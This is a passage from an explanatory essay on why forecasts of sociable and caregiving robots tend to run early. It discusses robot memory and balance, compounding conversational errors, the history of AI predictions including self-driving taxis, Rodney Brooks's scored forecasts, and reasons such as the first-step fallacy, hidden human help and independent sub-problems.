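A more promising design would keep a dated record of events outside the model and distinguish what the woman said from what the robot inferred. It could then replace "she has quarrelled with her son" with "they made up on Thursday" without losing the history. Mathur and colleagues recommend letting people choose, edit and delete the data that a system uses about them. That would protect privacy and also help with shared memory, because the woman could check what the robot has stored. The robot would still have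 to judge when to use this information, because even with an accurate memory it might greet the son by asking about the quarrel.

### Holding someone up

Timing and memory require a robot to process information, but supporting the woman when she sways also requires it to manage weight and balance. Brooks predicts that walking humanoids will remain unsafe to be near people until at least 2036, unless engineers develop new kinds of mechanical systems. He expects robots' hands to remain far worse than human hands until at least then too.

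A two-legged robot has to keep correcting its balance, so if its motors stop, it can fall on the person it is helping, whereas a wheeled cart that loses power stays where it is. A light robot such as NEO does less damage when it falls, but it is also easier to pull over.

A rough calculation with illustrative dimensions shows the conflict. Suppose a 30 kg robot stands upright and still, with its weight centred 12 cm behind its toes, and the woman presses down on its hand, 28 cm in front of its toes. The robot starts to tip when her load times 28 exceeds 30 times 12, or at about 13 kg, only a fraction of an adult's weight. A 60 kg robot of the same shape could take about 26 kg, but it would hit her with twice the energy if it fell. A robot can hold more by leaning back or taking a step, as a person would, but it would have to do so almost instantly and without pulling her off her feet.

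It would also need to grip her firmly enough to help without bruising her, and the right force differs from person to person. Trial and error is a poor way to learn this because the robot could drop and injure many older people in the process. Simulations and weighted dummies can replace some of that practice, but dummies don't panic or grab the robot as a person might.

Existing machines have parts of the solution. Brooks's warehouse cart yields safely when someone pushes it, and NEO's new hands can sense touch. For supporting a person's weight, the most promising design is probably a heavy, low base on wheels with arms that give way slightly under load. It would be hard to tip over and wouldn't collapse if it lost power, but it couldn't climb stairs. Brooks's company makes wheeled robots, so he is not a neutral judge of legs, but the balance problem does not depend on his opinion.

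### How errors add up

Even a robot that rarely makes mistakes will make some if it talks for long enough. Suppose it handles each exchange correctly 99% of the time. The chance that it gets through 100 exchanges without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At the pace of the conversations that Jiang and colleagues recorded, a speaker takes about 100 turns in a little over an hour. ElliQ's users, who interact with it more than 30 times a day, would reach 100 interactions in about three days.

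Now suppose the robot and its partner notice and repair nine errors in ten. The chance of an unrepaired error falls from 1% to 0.1% per exchange, and the chance of getting through 100 exchanges without one rises to about 90%. In general, if *p* is the chance of an error, *r* the share of errors repaired and *n* the number of exchanges, the chance of no unrepaired error is (1 − *p*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. The table shows the results for 100 exchanges.

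| Success per exchange | No repair | Half of errors repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 8% | 61% |
| 99% | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

Repair matters as much as accuracy, since repairing half of the errors has the same effect as making half as many. A robot that is right 95% of the time but repairs nine errors in ten does better than one that is right 99% of the time and repairs none. But even with repair, the 90% chance of having no unrepaired errors falls back to 37% after 1,000 exchanges, or about a month with ElliQ.

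The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors probably come in clusters. A robot that can't hear well over the television will misunderstand one remark after another, and one that has mixed up two grandchildren will keep confusing them. At the same average error rate, clustering leaves more conversations free of errors but makes the rest much worse.

Whether a repair succeeds may also depend on what caused the error. If the robot missed a remark because it cannot read the woman's tone, it will probably miss the annoyance in her voice afterwards. The models that judged Jibo's conversations were at best slightly better than chance at detecting its errors, so repairing nine in ten errors is an ambitious target for a robot on its own. It also can't simply apologise more often, because if it wrongly suspected a mistake in 5% of its good exchanges, it would offer about five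 needless apologies for every real error.

Full-duplex speech lets a person interrupt a robot and correct it at once, which may be one of its main practical benefits. Most of the newer systems that He and colleagues tested responded properly to at least 90% of interruptions. But the person has to be willing to speak up, and a woman close to tears may just stop talking. Mathur and colleagues note that most models learn from cues that are present and not from missing ones, such as a reply that never comes.

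Some errors cannot be repaired. If a robot mishears the name of a woman's son, she can correct it, but if it lets go of her arm as she stands up, a correction comes too late to prevent a fall, so *r* is zero.

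## What did earlier forecasters expect, and what happened?

Since the 1950s, researchers have forecast machines that can talk, joke and work alongside people. Some of the best-known forecasts appear below with their outcomes. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes several of the early ones. The 1970 forecast comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine.

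| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | US Navy, according to the *New York Times* | The perceptron will walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious | No date | The machine did none of this, but later neural networks can see, talk and write |
| 1960 | Herbert Simon | Machines will be able to do any work a person can do | 1980 | Wrong, and still wrong for most physical and social work |
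| 1961 | Claude Shannon | Laboratories will produce something close to the robots of science fiction | 1971–1976 | A wheeled robot that could plan a route and push blocks |
| 1970 | Marvin Minsky, in a disputed quotation | A machine will have average human intelligence, play office politics and tell jokes | 1973–1978 | Wrong, though machines learned to tell passable jokes more than 40 years later |
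| 2007 | David Levy | Loving and marrying robots will be normal | About 2050 | Not yet due |
| 2015–2019 | Newspapers, carmakers and Elon Musk | Self-driving cars will be common | 2020 | Wrong, though one company, Waymo, ran driverless taxis in parts of five US cities by the end of 2025 |

### What the early forecasters said

The perceptron was a simple learning machine and an ancestor of today's neural networks. The newspaper's report set no deadline, so the forecast can't be late. The perceptron's inventor, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, made a more modest forecast than the Navy. He thought a perceptron might eventually learn, make decisions and translate languages, and neural networks now do all three. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the original perceptrons could solve only a narrow range of problems. Research on neural networks nearly stopped for a decade, and Rosenblatt's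 idea looked wrong until about 2010.

Simon was an economist and psychologist who helped to found AI research. Mitchell dates his forecast to 1960, while American Heritage (2001) gives its deadline as 1985, but he was wrong whichever date is used. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) discusses a 1960 essay in which Simon set out his views in more detail than in the famous sentence. He expected computers to match the brain's problem-solving within a decade. He also thought that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation, and that science would by then have a tested theory of how thinking interacts with emotions, attitudes and values. But he thought replacements for human eyes, hands and legs were much further off.

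Simon expected companies to keep managers for social work, even if computers could do it faster, because computers would have a greater advantage at other work. In his example, computers are a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, so companies would give the investment decisions to computers and leave the grievances to executives. His figures were only illustrations, but they assumed that a computer could handle a grievance as well as an executive, which nobody had shown.

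Langlois thinks the essay's predictions about work held up remarkably well, perhaps better than Simon's bolder ones about AI. Simon judged his own record more favorably. In a 1994 interview, he said all his predictions had come true except one from the 1950s, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a less specific prediction, of something "not too far from" a science-fiction robot. By his deadline, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had built Shakey, which it developed between 1966 and 1972. SRI's *Shakey the Robot* describes it as the first mobile robot that could perceive and reason about its surroundings. Darrach watched it push a ramp against a platform, roll up and shove a block off the top. On a generous reading, this partly fulfilled Shannon's prediction. However, Shakey understood only about 100 words of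 written English and could not hear.

The forecast in *Life* comes closest to predicting social competence. Darrach quotes Minsky as promising a machine that could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". It would then educate itself and reach genius level within months. Office politics in particular requires knowing who is allied with whom and what one can say in front of them.

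Minsky later insisted that Darrach had misquoted him. The article is careless in places, such as when it calls Alan Turing "Ronald". The quoted timetable of three to eight years was also much shorter than Minsky's 1967 prediction that the problem of AI would be largely solved "within a generation". But the quotation isn't out of character, since American Heritage reports that he also said in 1967 that within ten years computers wouldn't even keep us as pets.

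The dispute matters less because Darrach also asked other researchers about the forecast. Many thought it was wishful, and a common reply was "give us 15 years", but all of them agreed that such a machine would come. Fifteen years meant about 1985, and that forecast was wrong too. By 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

The same article contained signs of trouble. Minsky and Papert had just started a two-year project to make a computer understand nursery rhymes. Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to explain to the machine that Mary had not eaten her little lamb for lunch. Today's language models can discuss Shakespeare and explain the joke about the lamb, but it is hard even to test whether a machine can play office politics.

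Levy's forecast is mainly about how people will feel. In *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007), he predicted that by about 2050 love with robots would be as normal as love between people, and that some people would marry robots. He had been less optimistic about computer chess. In 1968 Levy, a chess master, bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet.

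The deadline for Levy's forecast about robots is more than twenty years away. The part about people's feelings is already plausible, given that Moxie's makers had to help parents explain to their children why the robot would stop working. But people can love a machine that understands very little about them. If Massachusetts legalised such marriages, as Levy expected, that would be better evidence of voters' attitudes than of robots' social competence.

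### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are robots that have to work among strangers. The record of forecasts and outcomes is fuller for them than for any social robot, because companies gave exact dates for when the cars would arrive and the public can now ride in them.

In a 2015 headline, the *Guardian* predicted that its readers would be permanent back-seat drivers from 2020. A year later *Business Insider* expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. In 2019 Musk promised that Tesla would have more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year. In 2017 Brooks compiled a list of 20 such predictions by executives. By January 2026 the predicted dates for 18 of them had passed, and by his count none of those 18 had come true, even after the predicted date.

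The most successful company is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company. At the end of 2025 it was carrying paying passengers, with nobody in the driver's seat, in parts of San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. One estimate put its fleet at about 1,800 cars in August 2025. Tesla had started a taxi service in Austin with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. General Motors had closed its service, Cruise, after one of the cars dragged an injured pedestrian.

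Waymo planned to add five more cities in 2026. In the mid-2026 update *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks expected it to succeed but also described setbacks. In May, the company withdrew its cars from freeways after several safety incidents. On 4 July, its cars caused hours-long traffic jams in the north of San Francisco as crowds went to watch the fireworks.

Waymo's cars also depend on three groups of people. Customer agents answer passengers who report a problem. Remote staff view images from a car's cameras and give it instructions, such as to turn left instead of right. Gig workers visit cars in person and earn about $20 for jobs like closing a door a passenger left open. Unlike people who teleoperate a humanoid, the remote staff don't steer the cars in real time. Waymo doesn't publish its intervention rate. Brooks reports a belief that driverless taxis send a request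 for help every few miles, and he expects the rate to determine whether such services can make money.

A low average rate of requests for human help would not be enough, because many requests can arrive at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put traffic lights out of action across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as drivers are supposed to, but the cars sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. But so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked busy junctions. Waymo paused the service and later began updating the cars to decide more for themselves during a power cut.

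In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars that each need one minute of help an hour, about 17 people can handle the average load. If every car asks for help within the same ten minutes, the company needs 100 people. Makers of home robots could face the same problem if a software fault made thousands of robots call for help at once, and someone being helped out of bed could not wait as long as a passenger in a stationary taxi.

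Brooks also had trouble with a Waymo as a pedestrian. In November 2025 he was receiving a heavy pallet outside his house on a steep, narrow street. The load stuck out beyond the side of the lorry, and an empty Waymo coming downhill tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked straight at the car until it backed away, but it tried again within a minute, and then a third time. Eventually it turned round and left. Brooks infers that a remote worker had pointed it uphill.

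Brooks could have waved a human driver back, or called out and pointed at the pallet. In his mid-2026 update, he observes that bystanders have no way to communicate with the cars, so the two can't cooperate. The Waymo stopped for him each time, as a safe car should, but only as it would for any obstacle. This is one critic's story, and it doesn't show how often such misunderstandings happen. Brooks contrasts the cars with his own company's warehouse carts, which anyone can grab and redirect, although warehouse staff have far more chance than passers-by to learn how a machine behaves.

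The taxis fall far short of what carmakers promised, since most people still can't buy a car that drives itself without help. But they arrived sooner than Brooks expected. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he admitted that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one. He does not count this as a failed forecast, because people help the cars and the cars are more limited than human drivers in where they stop. Those are fair objections to calling the cars fully autonomous, but his date was probably several years too late as a forecast of what passengers would be able to use.

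### Brooks's own forecasts

Brooks published his forecasts on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Several are about abilities a robot would need to live with people.

| Forecast | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's score by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and doesn't fall into repeated patterns | Demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic |
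| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product no earlier than 2030 | No demonstration yet, and the product may be later still |
| A robot that physically helps older people with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, scored early |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
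| A robot that understands its own existence, or that of humans, as a six-year-old understands humans | Not before 2050 | Open |

In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his forecasts had held up well but were slightly too optimistic, although he thinks many readers in 2018 considered him a pessimist. The form of his forecasts helped him, because only fast progress can disprove a prediction that a robot will arrive no earlier than 2028. Brooks would have scored just as well on care for older people if every laboratory had given up on the problem. His successes are good evidence that the optimists were wrong, but weaker evidence that he knew how long the work would take.

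The forecast about conversation was riskier, because it gave a date by which people would be using the agent. In January 2024 Brooks judged that half of it had come true. People could talk to ChatGPT aloud, and it did not fall into recognisable patterns, but it remembered nothing beyond the current conversation. Two years later he concluded he had been too optimistic.

He may have been too hard on himself, because his forecast was a near miss as originally worded. By 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, which is at least a basic form of the long-term context he had described. The forecast clearly missed the higher standard he set in his 2026 comments, an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations".

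In mid-2026, Brooks wrote that a robot able to do several of the tasks involved in caring for older people was much further away than his 2028 date implied. He said nobody had reliably demonstrated even one of these tasks, such as getting someone out of bed or helping them to wash. He had expected research funders to respond to ageing populations by paying for the basic engineering, but they had not.

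Brooks was equally unimpressed by humanoids in homes. He compared the homes in companies' demonstrations to film sets, with wide, clear walkways and no people. He helped found a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in real homes, so he knows the conditions robots face there. But he wrote this before Figure announced its test in 30 unfamiliar homes, which was more serious than the demonstrations he described. Even that test does not clearly satisfy his forecast, because Figure scored chores rather than the ability to cope with steps and clutter.

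The last two forecasts may be hard to score even in 2050. A robot only has to *seem* as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, and some robot owners might already say theirs does. Brooks doesn't name a test for the comparison with a six-year-old. Language models can answer many false-belief questions that children of that age get right, but he clearly has more in mind.

### The forecasts that people forget

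Many of these early forecasts are famous because they failed. Writers keep repeating Minsky's forecast of three to eight years because it is funny, and they have little reason to repeat a sober forecast that came true. The famous cases show that leading researchers have sometimes been badly wrong about machines and people, but not how often.

Some less famous forecasts did better. In 1984 the computer scientist Drew McDermott imagined that funding for AI would collapse in five years because expectations had been too high, and that autonomous vehicles would be among the disappointments. Mitchell notes that an "AI winter", a period when confidence and funding fall sharply, began about five years after his warning. In 2008 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. That now looks roughly right for programming and mathematics, though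 not for robots. Turing's forecast for his imitation game also came true, about 25 years late.

Progress can also be faster than sceptics expect. In 2021 Mitchell listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder to build than many people expected. This was a fair account of the previous sixty years, but anyone who used it to predict the next five would have been surprised by ChatGPT, which appeared the following year.

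Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, asked whether people should adjust their present views to correct for patterns in earlier predictions. Such a correction should be based on a broad collection of forecasts, including the dull ones, rather than a few notorious quotations. Armstrong and Sotala, for example, used a database of 95 forecasts.

Famous successes can mislead in the same way, because they leave out people who committed just as heavily to technologies that failed. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews admits that he thought it was a bad bet when several people devoted their careers to AI about a decade ago. The bet succeeded beyond anything he had imagined. But his examples are people who became prominent in AI, such as Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety organisation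 Redwood Research.

Forecasts that are still open avoid this problem, because nobody can choose them for their outcomes. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid robot company who expects humanoids to be in 10% of US households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030. At the rate of the first nine months of 2026, manufacturers will ship somewhat more than 50,000 humanoids worldwide this year. To reach 13 million homes by the end of 2030, they would have to more than triple shipments every year and send every robot to a different American home.

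## Why do forecasts leave out the hard parts?

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986) that he had always thought AI would probably be a difficult scientific problem. Twenty years later, according to Mitchell, he summed up the field's first half-century as "AI was harder than we thought".

People can know that a problem is hard and still underestimate it. Critics have offered several explanations, most of them about how forecasters predict what a machine will soon do from what it has just done. Another explanation is simple arithmetic, which can mislead even forecasters who have judged each separate problem correctly.

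### Treating an early success as a first step

By 1964 Daniel Bobrow, a doctoral student at MIT, had written STUDENT, a program that solved algebra problems stated in English. It split sentences at words such as "times" and "equals" and turned the pieces into equations. It failed on the phrase "the number of times I went to the movies" because it treated "times" as a multiplication sign. Bobrow acknowledged how little the program understood, but he also called it a first step towards conversation with computers.

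The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel considered this kind of optimism a mistake, now known as the first-step fallacy. He argued that getting a computer to do something a little is far easier than getting it from there to doing it well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus added that an early success may not be a step towards the goal at all. His brother Stuart, whom Mitchell quotes, compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon.

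Both objections apply to sociable robots. A robot that answers bad news with a fitting sentence has done a little of what a good friend does, but it may be unable to judge when to stop talking or what to remember next week. Its conversation could also improve every year without making it any better at physically supporting a woman who sways on her feet.

But some first steps do lead to more general systems. Mitchell lists the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the language model GPT-3 among the systems that people hailed as steps towards general AI. Neither Deep Blue nor Watson became a general system, but GPT-3 led directly to ChatGPT. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, a response to Mitchell's paper, argued that GPT-3 was already partly general, unlike a chess program. It added that even narrow methods can transfer, as when DeepMind moved quickly from AlphaGo,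 which played only Go, to MuZero, which also mastered some Atari video games.

Sceptics have made bad forecasts too. In *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (1959), Bar-Hillel argued that computers could not translate well without human help. His best-known example was "The box was in the pen", which a translator can get right only by knowing that a toy box fits in a playpen and not in a writing pen. Mitchell counts translation among the tasks that proved relatively easy for machines. Dreyfus doubted that a computer could move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong, at least according to Papert's mocking account in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), but robots have since learned to play it. Papert accused him of assuming that no algorithm could do a job because he could not imagine one.

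How a program performs when the task gets harder is a better guide for forecasts than its first success. Bobrow could teach his program STUDENT that distance equals speed times time, but it could not use the formula twice in one problem. Language models, by contrast, kept improving with more training of much the same kind.

### Names that promise too much

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, blamed some of the field's overconfidence on its vocabulary. If a programmer calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, both the programmer and other people may believe that it understands. McDermott called such labels "wishful mnemonics". He suggested naming the loop G0034 instead, and then trying to convince someone that G0034 did some part of understanding. Mitchell extends the complaint to tests, which researchers often name after the skill they hope to measure.

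GPT-4o scored far below psychology students on an empathy questionnaire, yet in another study most participants tended to find a model's replies more empathetic than a person's. These results seem to conflict only because both studies use the word "empathy" for what they measure. Someone who followed McDermott's advice might rename the first test "agreement with statements about one's own feelings" and the second "readers' ratings of written replies". Those names would make it clearer that neither test measures whether a robot will notice when someone is about to cry.

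Everyday verbs can mislead in the same way. Marvin Minsky called them "suitcase words" because people pack many meanings into them. Brooks (2017) points out that learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning a tune, so progress in "machine learning" may involve only one kind of learning. A company might advertise a robot that "remembers you" when it only stores your name and birthday.

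Benchmarks often lack good evidence that they measure the ability they are named after. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published up to 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. One artificial task is a theory-of-mind test in which a model reads invented conversations and answers questions about what the characters believe.

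According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), inferring a hidden ability from a test score requires a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities, and test items that sample the behaviour the theory links to it. A theory of empathy would have to explain whether recognising a feeling, sharing it and acting on it are one ability or three. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggests that combining many separate measurements can improve an estimate even if each benchmark has problems. This works only if the benchmarks have different flaws. If every empathy test describes the situation in words, combining the tests will not show whether a model can notice the situation without a description.

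Loose names may do less harm among specialists. McDermott conceded that most AI researchers know the pitfalls of their field, and Mitchell's reviewer finds it easy to replace phrases like "AlphaGo's goal" with precise ones. Journalists and investors are less likely to make that correction. A name can also make people too pessimistic. Someone who sees a low score for "empathy" may conclude that the model cannot tell when a person is sad.

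### Seeing a mind in the machine

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box. Nearly all described the shapes as characters with intentions, who chased each other or fought. Two decades later, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote the chatbot ELIZA, whose best-known script turned users' statements into questions, as some therapists do. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room.

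*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes the error of treating evidence that a system can play the part of a conscious subject as evidence that a subject exists. The paper is about consciousness, but forecasters can make a similar mistake about social competence. Suppose a robot pauses, tilts its head and says "That must be hard." A forecaster who takes the pause as a sign of understanding will think engineers have already solved the problem of understanding and leave it out of the forecast.

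This tendency has limits. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, judges could compare ELIZA with a real person and usually picked the person. Robot demonstrations rarely include a person for comparison.

For some purposes, it may not matter whether a robot's understanding is real. If a lonely man feels better because a robot seems to care about him, a forecast of how well robots comfort people should count that. A forecast of how well they look after people needs a stricter standard, because a man who wrongly believes the robot will notice if he falls is in more danger than one who knows it won't.

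### From one performance to general competence

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) and again in 2017, Brooks warned against judging machines the way people judge one another, from small samples of what they can do. This usually works with people. If a stranger gives clear directions, it is reasonable to ask the same person how to pay on the bus. Brooks's example was a system that could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in the park". A person who said that would also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that Frisbees aren't food, but the system lacked this knowledge.

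Today's language models can answer such questions, so the example is dated, but the inference can still fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The questions came in families of four close variants, and the paper also estimated how often a model would be right on all 16 tries at a family, four for each variant. The average for the five best models was 86%.

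If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The errors must therefore cluster in certain families, which suggests persistent weaknesses more than random mistakes. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. The test probably makes the models look worse than a random set of easy questions would, because it includes only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models, but they had only one attempt each, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%.

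Even within vision, a model's score on one task is a poor guide to its score on another. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,876 visual questions that people find easy and removed those that models also found easy. GPT-6 Astra solved 83% of the questions about fine distinctions but only 32% in a category made up mostly of counting. In *FlowBench* (2026), the same model judged spatial relations, such as which object is closer, correctly 94% of the time, compared with 87% for people. The people and the models answered different sets of questions, however. A forecaster who saw only one of these tests might conclude that machine vision was far below human level or already above it, depending on which one.

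Social skills may be just as uneven. In people, noticing a social mistake and being able to explain it usually go together, but the models that judged Jibo's conversations were much closer to human performance at explaining mistakes than at noticing them.

Judging a machine by one failure is also unreliable. Brooks observes that people stop asking a shop assistant for directions after being sent to the wrong aisle, but a model that miscounts coffee mugs may still be excellent at mathematics. Kelly and colleagues note that AI has helped make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and nobody could have predicted this progress from the counting error.

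### Help that the audience doesn't see

At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus humanoids served drinks and chatted with guests while employees partly controlled them from a distance. Guests who did not know this could easily have thought robots had mastered party conversation.

People can also help before or after the machine acts. Brooks notes that a team of more than 100 scientists supported AlphaGo when it played the Go champion Lee Sedol. He also says search engines show several results because users can choose the relevant one. If each of five results has an independent 40% chance of being right, at least one will be right 92% of the time. A robot comforting someone can't offer five remarks and let the person choose the best. Test scores can include a similar advantage. For example, Su and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of three attempts was correct.

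In conversation, people may help a robot without noticing. They may speak more clearly, wait five seconds for its answer, rephrase a question it has misunderstood, or laugh off an odd remark. An engineer who demonstrates the robot every week will be especially good at this. The same robot might seem much less capable with someone who is tired, upset or hard of hearing, and these are often the people who need help.

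Still, a demonstration with an operator can be informative. If a person can fold a sweater using NEO's hands, the hands are good enough for that task, and the remaining problem is control. Recordings of operators can also help train the robot. And a machine can be useful before it is fully independent, as Waymo's taxis are with the help of remote staff. But the audience needs to know which parts the robot did alone.

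### Four speeds of change

Even a genuine advance can lead to a bad forecast about when people will benefit from it. In the August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that people confuse four processes that run at different speeds.

| Process | Time needed, according to Brooks | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration | The neural networks behind today's language models took about 60 years |
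| Hype | Can build up very quickly | "AI agents" went from no bus adverts in San Francisco in mid-2025 to most AI adverts on buses a year later |
| Deployment at scale | Typically 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware | He saw a talk about a self-driving car in 1987, and Waymo is now licensed to run about 4,000 in San Francisco |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of large-scale deployment | Electricity in the home, air travel and container shipping |

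Brooks adds that once an idea works in the laboratory, there is often a "gold rush", with major improvements every six months or so. Someone who starts paying attention at this point may expect the whole process to move at that pace. Spoken conversation seems to be in such a phase now, with several companies releasing systems that listen while they speak. Its recent speed is poor evidence of how soon a robot will be able to help someone out of bed, because engineers have yet to produce a reliable demonstration of that.

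The confusion also makes forecasts hard to compare. On Brooks's figures, if a laboratory first demonstrated safe physical care in 2035, robots that provide it would probably not be common before 2055. One forecaster could therefore say 2035 and another 2055 when they disagree only about what "having" such robots means.

In a comment on the essay, a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, perhaps 10 years instead of 20 to 50. Brooks replied that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake about every technology in his examples. But he chose the examples, and conversational AI has spread much faster than his figure for software. Less than four years after ChatGPT's release, more than 150 million people a week were talking to it. Brooks could fairly respond that a company takes longer to reorganise its work around new software than a person takes to open an app.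 His longer estimate is also more plausible for robots, which need factories, spare parts and repairs. Once many homes have capable robots, though, a software update could give every one of those robots a new skill overnight.

Brooks has also warned against too much pessimism about the long run. In 2017 he cited Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The US military developed GPS to place bombs precisely and nearly cancelled it several times, but GPS now helps guide planes, synchronise power grids and track runners.

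### Six problems or one?

A forecaster could avoid all these mistakes and still go wrong when combining estimates. To interact with people as people do, a robot has to time its speech, handle ambiguous situations, learn from conversation, remember a relationship, repair its mistakes and support someone's weight. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these six problems has a median solution time of five years, so researchers have an even chance of solving any one of them within that time. If the chance of solving a problem that is still open is the same every year, it is about 13% a year.

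If each of the six problems has a median solution time of five years, and the probability that researchers have solved a given problem after *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/5), then the probability that they have solved all six is (1 − 2^(−*t*/5))^6, provided the problems are independent. After five years, this is (1/2)^6, or 1.6%. It reaches 50% when 1 − 2^(−*t*/5) equals the sixth root of 0.5, about 0.891. Solving for *t* gives 5 × log₂(1/0.109), or about 16 years. If a single advance solves all six problems, the median stays at five years.

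| Independent advances needed | Median time until all have arrived | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 9 years | 25% | 56% |
| 3 | 11 years | 13% | 42% |
| 6 | 16 years | 1.6% | 18% |
| 12 | 21 years | 0.02% | 3% |

If the six problems are independent and each has a median solution time of five years, a forecast that the robot will arrive in five years will be about 11 years too early. Faster research would shorten the wait but would not remove this error. If every median fell to two and a half years, solving all six problems would still take about eight years.

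The calculation leaves out the time needed to combine the six solutions in one affordable machine. It also assumes that every problem has a solution and that the chance of finding it in a given year doesn't rise with the years of work already done. If progress builds up steadily, the solutions may arrive closer together, and needing all six will add less time.

Much of the dispute between optimists and sceptics is about which row of the table applies. Optimists can point out that the same general method made language models better at translation, jokes, stories about beliefs and planning. The same may be true of physical skills, since Figure's general training on human behaviour improved its robots' results on all three household chores. Sceptics can reply that Google's model for robots was no better than its general model at noticing that a person had left or at waiting for an answer. Kelly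 and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text, so an advance in one area may do little for another.

*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) raises the possibility that human intelligence is mostly a collection of brittle, specialised skills. If so, a machine with millions of specialised modules could count as generally intelligent, and engineers might build a sociable robot without discovering a unifying principle behind social competence. But the robot would not necessarily arrive sooner, because each skill may need its own solution.

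The six problems are probably partly linked. Timing, ambiguity, learning, memory and repair depend heavily on how a model processes speech, images and past events, so one advance could plausibly help with all five. Supporting a person's weight also depends on motors, balance and the robot's mass, which a better language model can't change. If each of these two advances has a median of five years, the median for achieving both is about nine. If physical support has a median of 15 years instead, the overall median rises to about 17, but a forecaster who forgot about physical support would still estimate five.

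## Does ease for people predict difficulty for machines?

Forecasters who include physical support must still estimate how long it will take. The best-known guide is Moravec's paradox, the claim that what is easy for people tends to be hard for machines, and vice versa. If it were reliable, forecasters could rank the remaining problems by how easily people solve them.

### The claim and two explanations

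The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had about a billion years to refine how animals sense the world and move through it, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". On this view, algebra feels difficult because people are bad at it, not because it is especially complicated.

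Marvin Minsky gave a different reason: "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best." A programmer can write down the steps of long division but not of recognising a face. Mitchell adds that this lack of awareness misled researchers about what mattered. Herbert Simon thought "everything of interest in cognition" took longer than 100 milliseconds, about the time a person needs to recognise their mother. As late as 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that machines could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second.

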